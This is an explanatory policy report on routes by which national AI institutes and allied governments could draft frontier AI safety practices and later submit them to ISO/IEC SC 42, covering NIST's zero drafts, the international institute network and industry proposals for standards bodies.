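# Developing frontier AI safety practice among allied governments before submitting it to ISO/IEC

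## The two-step route and the bodies involved

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, including those that may have dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a weapon. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical institutes that test these models and document their testing methods. Some of those governments would like their methods to become international standards. One route has two steps. First, a national institute writes a practice and a small group of partner governments refines it. Then a national body, the organisation that holds a country's vote in the international standards system, submits the text to ISO and IEC, which together write standards for most of the world's industries.

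Both steps exist, but so far mostly as separate programmes. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, is piloting "zero drafts", which are full preliminary texts that it prepares with public input and plans to submit to a standards body, as NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* explains. Partner governments agree guidance in an international network of institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions standards bodies among the parties the network must coordinate with, but gives no date for submitting a text to one.

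### Standards, guidance and pre-standardization

ISO and IEC define "standard" more narrowly than everyday usage, which often applies the word to any respected set of instructions. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use. The definition is narrower mainly because it also requires that the parties have reached consensus on the text and that a recognised body has approved it. Consensus here means broad agreement, with no important party maintaining its opposition on a point of substance, and does not require unanimity.

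Government guidance need not meet either condition. An agency may consult widely, but it decides the wording itself and publishes on its own authority, so it can issue and revise guidance quickly. NIST makes the same distinction, separating the voluntary guidelines that it and other agencies write for private firms from standards. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is guidance, even though later standards refer to it.

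The partner governments' first joint document, published in July 2026, is also guidance. It covers automated evaluation of large language models, in which software gives a model a set of test questions and scores the answers, often using a second model. Ten members' institutes support the document, but no standards body has approved it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished the text as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) for evaluators who assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. A ministry's endorsement may bring such a document more readers, but it does not change the document's formal status.

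The literature on AI institutes blurs this distinction. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) names standards as one of the institutes' three core functions, alongside research and cooperation, and counts as standards any guidelines and protocols that directly influence what industry does. Much of that output would not count as a standard at ISO.

Pre-standardization covers the research, drafting and testing that come before a text enters a formal standards body. NIST regards it as one of three jobs for institutes like itself, along with contributing expertise to standards committees and helping organisations adopt the finished documents. The whole first step of the route, from an institute's outline to the partners' agreed text, is pre-standardization. The institute controls the topic, the timetable and the choice of whom to consult until the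 text enters ISO/IEC, whose procedures then determine who may comment and who may vote.

Standards are normally voluntary. According to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*, one becomes a technical regulation only when a regulator refers to it. A legislature can copy the standard's text into a regulation or cite it by number. It can also write a general duty into law and presume that anyone who follows the standard has met that duty. Firms can still comply in other ways, but following the standard is the safest. Without any legislation, a ministry or bank that buys an AI system can also require its supplier by contract to follow a named standard, and the supplier then owes compliance to the customer.

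Guidance can be cited in these ways too, so a document's formal label does not fully determine its effect. International standards do have one advantage in trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers products, requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and suit the purpose. Agreement among ten governments does not by itself give a document this status.

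### ISO, IEC and the national bodies

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is an independent, non-governmental organisation founded in 1947 and based in Geneva. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1* puts its membership at more than 170 countries. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, handles electrical and electronic technology, while ISO handles nearly everything else except telecommunications. Computing falls under both, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI.

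At a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42, which first met in April 2018. By December 2020, according to an archived ISO page, SC 42 had published 6 standards and had 22 more under development. It had 31 participating members, who are expected to vote, and 16 observers. In June 2026 ISO credited it with 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' development goals. The two counts may not cover the same range of documents, but SC 42's output has clearly grown. Some current projects are close to the institutes' own subject. NIST lists work on testing AI systems, on risks in generative AI and on a common data format for reporting AI incidents. The testing work includes two parts on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

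Each country takes part through a single national body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the member for the United States, the British Standards Institution (BSI) for the United Kingdom and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) for China. None of these is an AI institute. NIST can write a text, argue for it and send experts to the working groups, but ANSI casts the American vote. NIST describes government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many in the American system. The UK institute has the same relationship with BSI. A government that takes the two-step route therefore has to persuade its own national body before it can persuade those of other countries.

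The United States runs the SC 42 secretariat through ANSI, and the chair, Wael Diab, is an American whose term lasts until the end of 2027. Other countries lead much of the technical work. When ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed the officers, the heads of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, and China's nominee led the group on computational approaches to AI.

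Organisations that are not countries can join as liaisons, which lets them see documents and take part in discussions but not vote. The European Commission, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, all have this status. The institutes' international network is not on ISO's list of liaisons, so a national body or another organisation with standing would have to introduce any text the network agrees.

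### National institutes and the Network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce on foundation models that the British government announced in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and later changed "Safety" to "Security". The United States also announced its own institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave and find that all are technical government bodies that work only on the safety of advanced AI, focus on testing models, and have no regulatory powers. Such an institute can publish a method and use it in its own tests, but it cannot order a developer to follow it, which is one reason its government might want a standard that regulators and customers can cite.

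The American institute is part of NIST and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since an executive order of September 2026, its official name has been CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and works with other parts of NIST on guidelines. The American contribution to the route also comes from a second office, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the zero drafts and coordinates the government's part in AI standardization. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its official tasks include helping NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation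 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states ("SI" is the new official term for AI). Partner governments may find it harder to share that aim than to share the testing methods.

These institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, below "the Network"). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, when the United Kingdom also became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, while MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. In its first best-practice document, the Network gives its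 purpose as building "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring and evaluating advanced AI (NAAIMES, 2026). Such recognition may come through a formal standard but does not require one.

The Network has ten members: the European Union, France and the United Kingdom in Europe; Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea in Asia and the Pacific; Canada and the United States in North America; and Kenya in Africa.

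The Network's members are only loosely "allied". Neither Kenya nor Singapore has a mutual-defence treaty with the United States, and the European Union is not a state. The members were all invited to join and share an interest in testing advanced AI. China is not a member, but it belongs to SC 42 and can vote there on any text the Network's members bring.

The members are also represented by different kinds of bodies. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* records that France takes part through INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, and the European Union through the safety unit of its AI Office. Unlike the British and American institutes, the AI Office is also a regulator, so it has a direct use for agreed testing methods. But the European Union has no national body and therefore no vote at ISO or IEC.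 Its member states vote separately, and most have no seat of their own in the Network.

### Measuring speed and uptake

Supporters of the route want it to produce methods soon enough to be useful, and they want the whole world to eventually use those methods. Both goals need more precise definitions before anyone can check them against the record.

A programme's speed can be measured by the time to the first usable guidance and by the time until ISO and IEC publish an international standard on the same subject. Guidance is usable if an evaluator or developer can follow it without waiting for another version. A programme can be fast by one measure and slow by the other, so a single figure for how long it took would hide the difference.

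Both timings also need a fixed starting point. The Network published its first best-practice document twenty months after its founding, but only five months after it released a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced in February 2026. The starting point matters for formal standards too. According to the meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 set up an advisory group in October 2019 for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations should manage AI. It approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and the project plan that October. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, which was 50, 44 or 38 months later, depending on where one starts. The fairest starting point is the earliest dated public record of work on the topic, because counting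 from formal approval leaves out the preparation, which the two-step route moves into the institutes.

Drafts make it hard to choose an end date when measuring how long guidance takes to produce. In December 2026, NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person at a task. Evaluators can try out the draft now, but NIST may still change it. The record should therefore include the dates of both the first public draft and the final text.

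Uptake means actual use, and it has five levels.

| Level | What counts | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | Their catalogues |
| National adoption | A national body issues the text as its own country's standard | National catalogues |
| Citation in law or contracts | A law, regulation, public tender or private contract refers to the standard | Legal texts, procurement documents |
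| Certification | An independent auditor confirms that an organisation or product meets the standard | Certificates and registers of certified firms |
| Changed practice at frontier developers | A developer tests, secures or releases its models differently because of the standard | Safety policies and model reports from before and after |

The levels do not have to come in this order. A developer may change its tests after reading an early draft, years before ISO and IEC publish anything, and a regulator can cite an international standard that its national body has never adopted. Certification is possible only for some documents, since an auditor needs requirements to check against and many ISO/IEC texts contain only descriptions or guidance. A certificate also does not prove that practice changed, because the company may already have worked that way, or the audit may have covered its management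 procedures but not the testing of its most capable models.

Changed practice is the hardest level to establish and the one that affects safety most directly. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a standard could spread to thousands of firms in dozens of countries without reaching the developers that matter most here. Conversely, every leading developer could follow a Network document that no country has adopted as a standard.

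A small group of governments can agree on a text quickly, but this may reduce uptake. ISO expects its International Standards to represent a worldwide consensus and makes special provision for the needs of developing countries. Governments that had no part in the early drafting have less reason to use the result, and if they reopen it at ISO/IEC, they can use up the time saved.

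## Deciding where a safety practice should start

A government with a promising way to test models or limit their risks can choose among five places to develop it for use by other countries. It can refine the practice with allies and submit it to ISO/IEC later (the two-step route). It can propose the practice to SC 42 at once. It can start with a group that includes both the United States and China. If the subject changes too fast for a formal standard, it can leave the practice permanently with institutes and industry consortia. Or it can help build a US-led forum whose own standards would be final.

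### Fort's three memberships

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) scores three groups of countries in which national institutes could work on safety standards, using three criteria. Responsiveness is the ability to write and revise standards as fast as AI changes. Legitimacy requires a broad range of participants and the endorsement of all the relevant countries. Expertise is the technical knowledge to write specific, feasible requirements.

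| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Types of standard it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Process and management; testing, performance and measurement | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management | Incident response and recovery plans |
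| SC 42's worldwide membership | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces and networking | Shared methods for interpretability |

The signatories, ten countries and the European Union, promised at a summit in May 2024 to promote international standards. The Network now has nearly the same members, with Kenya but without Germany and Italy. Fort wrote before the Network launched, so her scores are predictions, which she supports with arguments rather than data from working committees.

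Two entries in her table fit poorly with her text. She gives the signatories a low score for legitimacy, yet writes that their exclusivity might only "slightly decrease" it. She also uses interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, as her example for the worldwide group. She doesn't explain this choice, but she cites a NIST plan that lists interpretability among the topics that need more basic science first.

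Fort mainly proposes parallel tracks rather than the two-step route. She concludes that the three memberships can coexist in a "multi-track system", with the institutes active in each to keep the work consistent. Terminology could start in SC 42 while testing methods start among the signatories, and neither would have to move. Only one sentence in her paper describes a sequence, in which the signatories' standards could later go to SC 42 to become international standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) likewise treats the institutes' own standards and their advice to ISO/IEC as separate approaches. Fort does not explain how a text that reflects the signatories' shared values would pass a vote by countries that do not share them, so her paper supports the first step of the route much better than the second.

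### Starting among allies

Supporters of starting among allied governments say it puts the people who test frontier models in charge of the first draft. A few like-minded institutes can agree quickly, try the method on real models and revise it when it fails. Other countries might then copy the result because they respect the institutes, especially if member governments make it binding at home. Fort calls this "the AISI effect", using the common abbreviation for AI safety institutes.

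The Network's first best-practice document took about half as long to produce as ISO/IEC 42001, which gives some early support to the claim that the Network is faster. But the comparison overstates the Network's advantage, because its guidance covers a narrower subject and did not need a worldwide vote.

Countries outside the group may regard the process as illegitimate. Fort expects resistance, particularly from China, but also from established standards bodies that would lose their leading position. Supporters can reply that every national body will have a say once the text reaches ISO/IEC, but this is convincing only if the partners are still willing to change it. Once their regulators have cited the text and their developers have built tests around it, each amendment costs them money, so they have a reason to oppose changes. Submitting the text early makes the supporters' reply more credible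 but gives the partners less time to test the method.

### Starting in SC 42

The main argument for starting in SC 42 is that regulators already know how to cite ISO/IEC standards, auditors can certify companies against some of them, and countries that helped write the first draft have less reason to reopen the text after publication. Starting there also saves governments from negotiating the same text twice.

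Roberts and Ziosi heard much of this case when they interviewed 50 specialists in AI standards for their 2025 paper, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* The interviewees credited the international standards bodies with strong reputations, sound procedures and broad representation. SC 42 then had 45 participating and 25 observing members. Some interviewees had an interest in the outcome, and one warned that certain standards-makers see every problem as a job for ISO.

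The usual objection to starting at ISO/IEC is delay, since ISO plans projects to last 18, 24 or 36 months and needs consensus at the end. Defenders point to a fast-track procedure and to another for Publicly Available Specifications, which lets an outside organisation submit a finished text. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that these solve the problem, because both are still slow compared with AI development and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to push through texts that suit them.

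A second, weaker objection is that Fort gives SC 42 a low score for expertise. She argues that its members are general standards organisations, most of which lack deep knowledge of AI. But these organisations nominate outside experts to the working groups. According to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, some large technology companies place staff on several countries' committees at once, and one interviewee described well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards. Such companies may have too much influence, but they bring technical knowledge. Fort's low score is also hard to reconcile with her high score for the US-China group's expertise, which she bases partly on both countries having many experts with ISO/IEC experience. Those experts can serve on SC 42.

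The low score is more accurate for tests of dangerous capabilities. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standards work, and the two researchers judged the links between standards bodies and national institutes to be weak. OpenAI has since become involved. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from June 2026, lists SC 42 among the bodies in which the company takes part, but does not say how many experts it sends or what they work on. Governments can also raise the score themselves by having their institutes advise the national standards body or by nominating institute staff as experts, as Fort recommends. They should start early, because one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

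The high score for legitimacy also needs correcting. Roberts and Ziosi found that members from poorer countries send smaller delegations and often abstain, so a seat on the committee does not guarantee a part in the drafting.

### Starting with the United States and China

If the United States and China agreed on a safety practice, it would cover most of the leading developers, and other countries would probably follow. The agreement might also reduce the pressure on each country to cut corners for fear of the other. Fort adds that a small group can address the two countries' particular grievances more directly than a worldwide committee can.

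Mistrust between the United States and China is the main obstacle. American officials have long suspected China of trying to manipulate international organisations, and China has little reason to join a forum made up mostly of American partners. Fort proposes that the American institute and a Chinese counterpart negotiate alone. China had no official AI safety institute when she wrote, but she names the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as doing comparable work. A bilateral text would still leave out every other country, along with most companies and civil society groups.

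After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and Beijing to "AI incidents". Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed notifying each other of incidents that reached the level of a national security risk, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). Officials who use such a channel will need to agree on what counts as an incident and how serious it is. Both governments therefore have a practical reason to write common definitions,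 but the September agreement does not contain any.

Researchers from different political blocs can also draft safety practices together without waiting for their governments. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), written by fifteen authors from several countries. A model specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The paper classifies these documents, gives guidance on writing them and lists eight open problems.

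The paper is an example of experts drafting together, but it does not test whether governments can agree. It offers independent guidance under its authors' own names, so no institute or national body had to accept the wording or defend it at home. The subject was also fairly easy, since many developers already publish their specifications and the documents need not reveal dangerous details. If governments based a standard on the paper, they would have to fit it to the commitments in the EU's code of practice. As GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains, signatories must describe the principles their model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse.

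### Leaving fast-moving questions to other bodies

Roberts and Ziosi propose a permanent division of labour. Standards bodies would handle "trailing-edge" questions, which are well-established problems where a general process or management standard will stay useful for years. National institutes and industry consortia would handle "leading-edge" questions, such as new methods of testing models.

The proposal depends on a distinction between standards and specifications. For a shipping container, one standard can give all the dimensions and performance requirements a manufacturer needs. For an AI model, an ISO/IEC standard might require the developer to carry out an evaluation, while a separate specification supplied the test. MLCommons, for example, could revise a benchmark every few months without changing the standard. Standards bodies and specification bodies would work as partners, but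 the detailed test would never have to become an international standard, as it would in the two-step route.

The two researchers studied only fairness in large language models and caution against generalising from it. Judging fairness depends more on values than testing hacking skill does. Their findings on slow procedures probably apply more widely, because every SC 42 project has to go through similar stages.

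AI companies are building their own leading-edge bodies. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation similar to the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI has promised to pursue industry standards "with or without government support". It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that independent assessors can check.

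Critics doubt that companies will follow safety rules that no government backs. The internet is a counterexample, since network operators adopted standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a more agile body that won out over ISO. But Roberts and Ziosi point out that the operators needed common protocols for their equipment to work together, whereas a company can sell an AI model without following any safety standard. It can also choose the most lenient of the many standards bodies. Several interviewees already felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents.

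One proposal is for a law or an ISO/IEC standard to refer to the detailed specifications, which would give them force. But if a law refers to whatever version of a test is current, the consortium that maintains the test can change a legal duty without any public vote. A regulator can avoid this by citing a dated version, but then has to update the reference each time the test improves.

### A US-led forum as the final venue

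OpenAI made several versions of this proposal during 2026. In May, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to build a global body that China might join, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy. In June, according to The Decoder, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when necessary.

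Altman gave the fullest argument for a forum in the *Financial Times* in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a body that would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. He argued that the body could restrain the commercial pressure on developers to race unsafely, and cited aviation and finance as precedents for technical rules that rival countries share. OpenAI says the United States should lead because the federal government has access to classified intelligence and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

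The version of 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, is closer to the two-step route. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the American centre CAISI and national industry bodies would set the standards, building on institutes in ten other countries. The list includes Germany and India, which are not members of the Network, and omits the European Union, which is a member. The standards would cover how to measure how far AI systems automate AI research, when a human must review that work, and how to classify and report incidents. They would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

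Enforcement is the weak point because outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre, whereas inspectors can visit a nuclear plant. SiliconANGLE cites analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, who urged the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Under Altman's July plan, a forum could withhold technology from those who break the rules. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a stronger measure, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify countries and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. OpenAI's September version drops compulsion, which makes it easier for governments to accept but does not meet the Brookings analysts' condition that the agreement be enforceable.

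Leadership by one country also makes it harder to persuade the others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust Washington to define global standards, and CAISI's official task of securing American dominance in the field gives other governments reason for the same doubt. OpenAI replies that the standards should not favour any country or company. Governments could test that promise by checking whether participants can outvote the United States. They should also remember that OpenAI is proposing rules for its own products.

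### Choosing a starting point for a particular practice

Much of this disagreement is about which practice to standardise. A government can decide where each practice should start by asking four questions, and it should expect to split some practices into parts that start in different places.

1. Do independent teams get similar results when they use the method? If they do not, institutes and researchers should keep working on it and publish it only as guidance.
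2. Would publication help an attacker or expose classified information? If so, the government should separate the sensitive details from the general procedure and share them only with trusted partners.
3. Does the practice depend on how much risk a society accepts, or on its own laws and values? If so, each government or a like-minded group should make that judgement, and an international standard should cover only how to express it.
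4. Is the practice of little use unless countries outside the group adopt it too? If so, those countries should help write the first draft, in SC 42 or in a smaller group that includes China.

A practice's maturity is the first consideration because agreeing early on an unreliable method spreads its errors. If a practice is immature but needs wide support, the institutes can invite outsiders to comment on the guidance before anyone proposes a standard.

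Methods for evaluating what a model can do are well suited to being developed among allies first. Scholefield and colleagues describe such evaluations as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can change the result considerably. NIST, however, counts shared testing practices among the topics ready for standardization. The two views are compatible if the general procedure, such as recording which model and tools the evaluators used, is more settled than the individual tests. Some test questions, for instance on biological weapons, must stay confidential. National values matter little here, and an institute can benefit from a good method even if no other country uses it. Once several institutes have reproduced each other's results, the partners could submit the general procedure to SC 42 and keep the tests themselves under their own control.

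A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The science for setting these thresholds is even weaker. A model that answers difficult questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon, and a convincing test might require a controlled trial with real people. Evidence about possible attackers is often classified. Even with perfect measurements, governments would have to decide how much danger to tolerate.

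Proposed thresholds for computing power vary widely, even though computing power is much easier to measure than capability. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would apply international rules to models trained with anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 order used 10²⁶. Governments should set capability thresholds nationally and compare them with close allies, and Fort also places them at this level. SC 42 could meanwhile define the terms in which a government states its threshold and the evidence behind it. A common limit would eventually need China's agreement, because developers could otherwise move their riskiest work to a country without a limit. Diplomats should negotiate that agreement, rather than a standards committee.

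The answers suggest starting an incident-report format in SC 42. The technical problem is modest, since a report needs agreed fields for what happened, which system was involved, how severe the harm was and what the developer did about it. The format can be public even when individual reports are secret. Severity levels involve some judgement, but governments can agree on a scale and still set different legal duties for each level. Early support from other countries matters most, because a warning is useless to a recipient who cannot interpret it. SC 42 already has a project on a common data format, and China can take part in it. Before the standard is finished, the United States and China could try the draft fields in their new incident channel and propose changes to the committee wherever their officials interpret the same report differently.

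## Drafting the practice in a national institute

When a practice starts outside ISO/IEC, a national institute usually writes the first text. NIST's zero drafts project is the clearest attempt so far to do this with a formal standard in mind. The UK's AI Security Institute is working on practices more directly concerned with frontier safety, though they are further from becoming a standard.

### How NIST prepares a zero draft

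NIST launched the project in March 2025 after hearing that some AI standards were needed urgently and that a much wider range of experts should help write them. Wider consultation can slow the work, so NIST consults before the formal process begins. Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, says in the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the agency plans to submit each text "at an advanced stage", which would give a committee detailed wording to negotiate from the start.

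NIST describes a process with five steps:

1. It proposes topics and asks the public which ones matter most. The pilot began with four: documentation of AI systems and data, TEVV (the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems), concepts for describing how AI systems are built, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. NIST chose the first two.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic and takes comments. Comments on the TEVV outline closed on 12 September 2025. An extended outline on documentation was open for comment from that day until 17 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on standard on documentation* (2025) records.
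3. It writes a full draft. The one on documentation appeared in July 2026, sixteen months after the launch.
4. It revises the draft, in several rounds if necessary.
5. It submits the result to a standards body.

Anyone can comment by email, and outside organisations can hold listening sessions for NIST staff. NIST also consults a working group that coordinates the federal government's part in AI standards. NIST asked commenters on the July draft to disclose any use of AI assistants, because it wanted practical experience that an assistant could not easily supply.

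Comments on that draft closed on 16 September 2026, and it is unclear what NIST has done since. Its project page, last updated on 30 July, describes the next revision as "possibly final" but gives no date. Later comments may still influence what NIST contributes to the formal process, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The TEVV work is further behind. NIST staff were turning both outlines into full text in March 2026, but at the end of July the project page still had only an outline for TEVV.

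NIST plans to send both texts to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. For a text to become a new project, INCITS/AI must propose it and SC 42 must then accept it. After that, NIST expects to contribute heavily but to have no more formal influence than any other participant, and it does not plan to maintain its own version.

### What the documentation draft asks developers to publish

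The July draft covers information that developers publish about their datasets and models. It applies to every type of AI model, from simple predictive models to large language models, including models that a developer keeps private (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*). Much of the text is advice, such as recording decisions throughout development and sharing the work among several people. The requirements are in two templates, one for datasets and one for models. The model template has eight main fields.

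| Field | Status | What a developer might publish |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | The model's name and version |
| Intended use | Optional | Tasks the model suits, and uses to avoid |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Licence terms and prohibited uses |
| Design | Optional | The model's structure, inputs and outputs |
| Training | Optional | Datasets, training objectives and settings |
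| Evaluation | Optional | Test methods, results and risk analyses |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Plans for updates, incidents and retirement |
| Governance | Recommended | Policies and risk frameworks the developer followed |

Using the template is voluntary, but a developer that claims to conform to it must fill in the required fields. Only one of the eight fields is required, so the developer of a frontier model could conform to the basic template by identifying the model and publishing nothing about its dangers.

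Anyone can write a profile, which adapts the template to a particular industry, level of risk or country. A profile can add fields or make optional ones compulsory, but it cannot relax the basic requirements. NIST supplies default profiles that go into much more detail. The one for datasets requires developers to disclose any personal information they know the data contains. It also requires a risk analysis if public evidence has already linked harm to that dataset or a similar one. This rule does not require a developer to report a new kind of risk that it is the first to discover.

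The draft's main limitation for frontier safety is that it defines a model as only the architecture and the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This leaves out guardrail classifiers, separate programs that check a model's output and can block dangerous answers. The same model may be much riskier without them. NIST's original topic included whole systems, but the agency narrowed it in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST did so because too little has been written about documenting complete systems and because it found no principled way to include some components and exclude others.

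The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, disagrees. In comments summarised in CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, it argues that many of the most serious risks come from the way components interact. The group found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems and wants NIST to commit to future work on them. NIST's caution is reasonable, because having several frameworks does not mean that experts agree on one. But a reader who wants to know how safe a frontier product is will need information the template does not cover.

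### What the TEVV draft will cover

NIST plans a general framework for deciding how to evaluate an AI system. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) begins by distinguishing four terms that people often confuse. If a ministry orders an AI system to sort applications, verification checks whether the system meets the written specification, and validation checks whether it meets the ministry's needs in actual use. Testing means measuring a defined characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure. Evaluation is the broadest term and includes the other three, along with less rigid methods such as interviews with users.

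The framework starts with an organisation's objectives, which staff turn into requirements and then into evaluation activities that fit their budget and skills. Early errors carry through to the result. In NIST's example, an organisation that treats security as a property of the model alone will miss weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure, however well it tests the model.

NIST considers the field too fast-moving to standardise specific methods, so it will list common ones in an appendix with their strengths and weaknesses. In the main text, it will tell evaluators to explain what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are and how long the results are likely to remain valid, but not which benchmark to use. These explanations would help readers of frontier evaluations, who need to know, for example, whether a model that failed to carry out a cyberattack was given realistic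 tools and enough attempts.

Neither zero draft is mainly about frontier safety. The TEVV outline lists preventing deliberate misuse as one possible objective, alongside privacy, quality and performance, and the documentation draft allows for risk analyses. But neither sets dangerous-capability thresholds or rules for securing a model during development. NIST's separate guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, is closer to the institutes' daily work.

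A frontier profile of the documentation template could fill part of the gap. An institute could make the evaluation field compulsory and add a field for dangerous-capability results, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. It could do this before SC 42 standardises any particular test. Safeguards around the model would be harder to include because the template covers only the model itself.

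### Judging whether a practice is ready

NIST sorts AI topics into three tiers by how ready they are for standardization. The last column of the table below gives a possible tier for some frontier practices, which NIST has not classified.

| Tier | NIST's examples | A frontier practice that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, TEVV methods and metrics, security and privacy | Reporting which model, tools and settings an evaluation used |
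| Needed, but requires more scientific work | Energy use, conformity assessment, datasets for testing | Shared question sets for measuring dangerous capabilities |
| Needed, but requires substantial foundational work | Interpretability, explainability, design of human-AI decision-making | Examining a model's internal activity for signs of deception |

To decide which tier a new practice belongs in, an institute can check whether independent teams get similar results, whether researchers agree on the main terms, and whether there is enough published work to draw on. Parts of one practice may belong in different tiers. In its work on TEVV, for example, NIST puts methods and metrics in the top tier but leaves specific methods out of the main text of its draft.

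None of the tiers fits a practice that is urgent but immature, as much of frontier safety is. Even if an institute publishes only guidance on such a practice, it may be unable to stop others from proposing a standard, because SC 42 sets its own programme. NIST puts conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard) in the second tier, yet SC 42 already has a project on conformity assessment schemes for AI, and NIST contributes to it.

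### The UK institute's work with developers

On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute set out plans for best practice in frontier AI development. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because some risks now appear during development. The institute wants new technical practices and controls for these risks. They would affect how a company runs and supervises its models internally, whereas NIST's documentation draft mostly concerns what a company tells the public.

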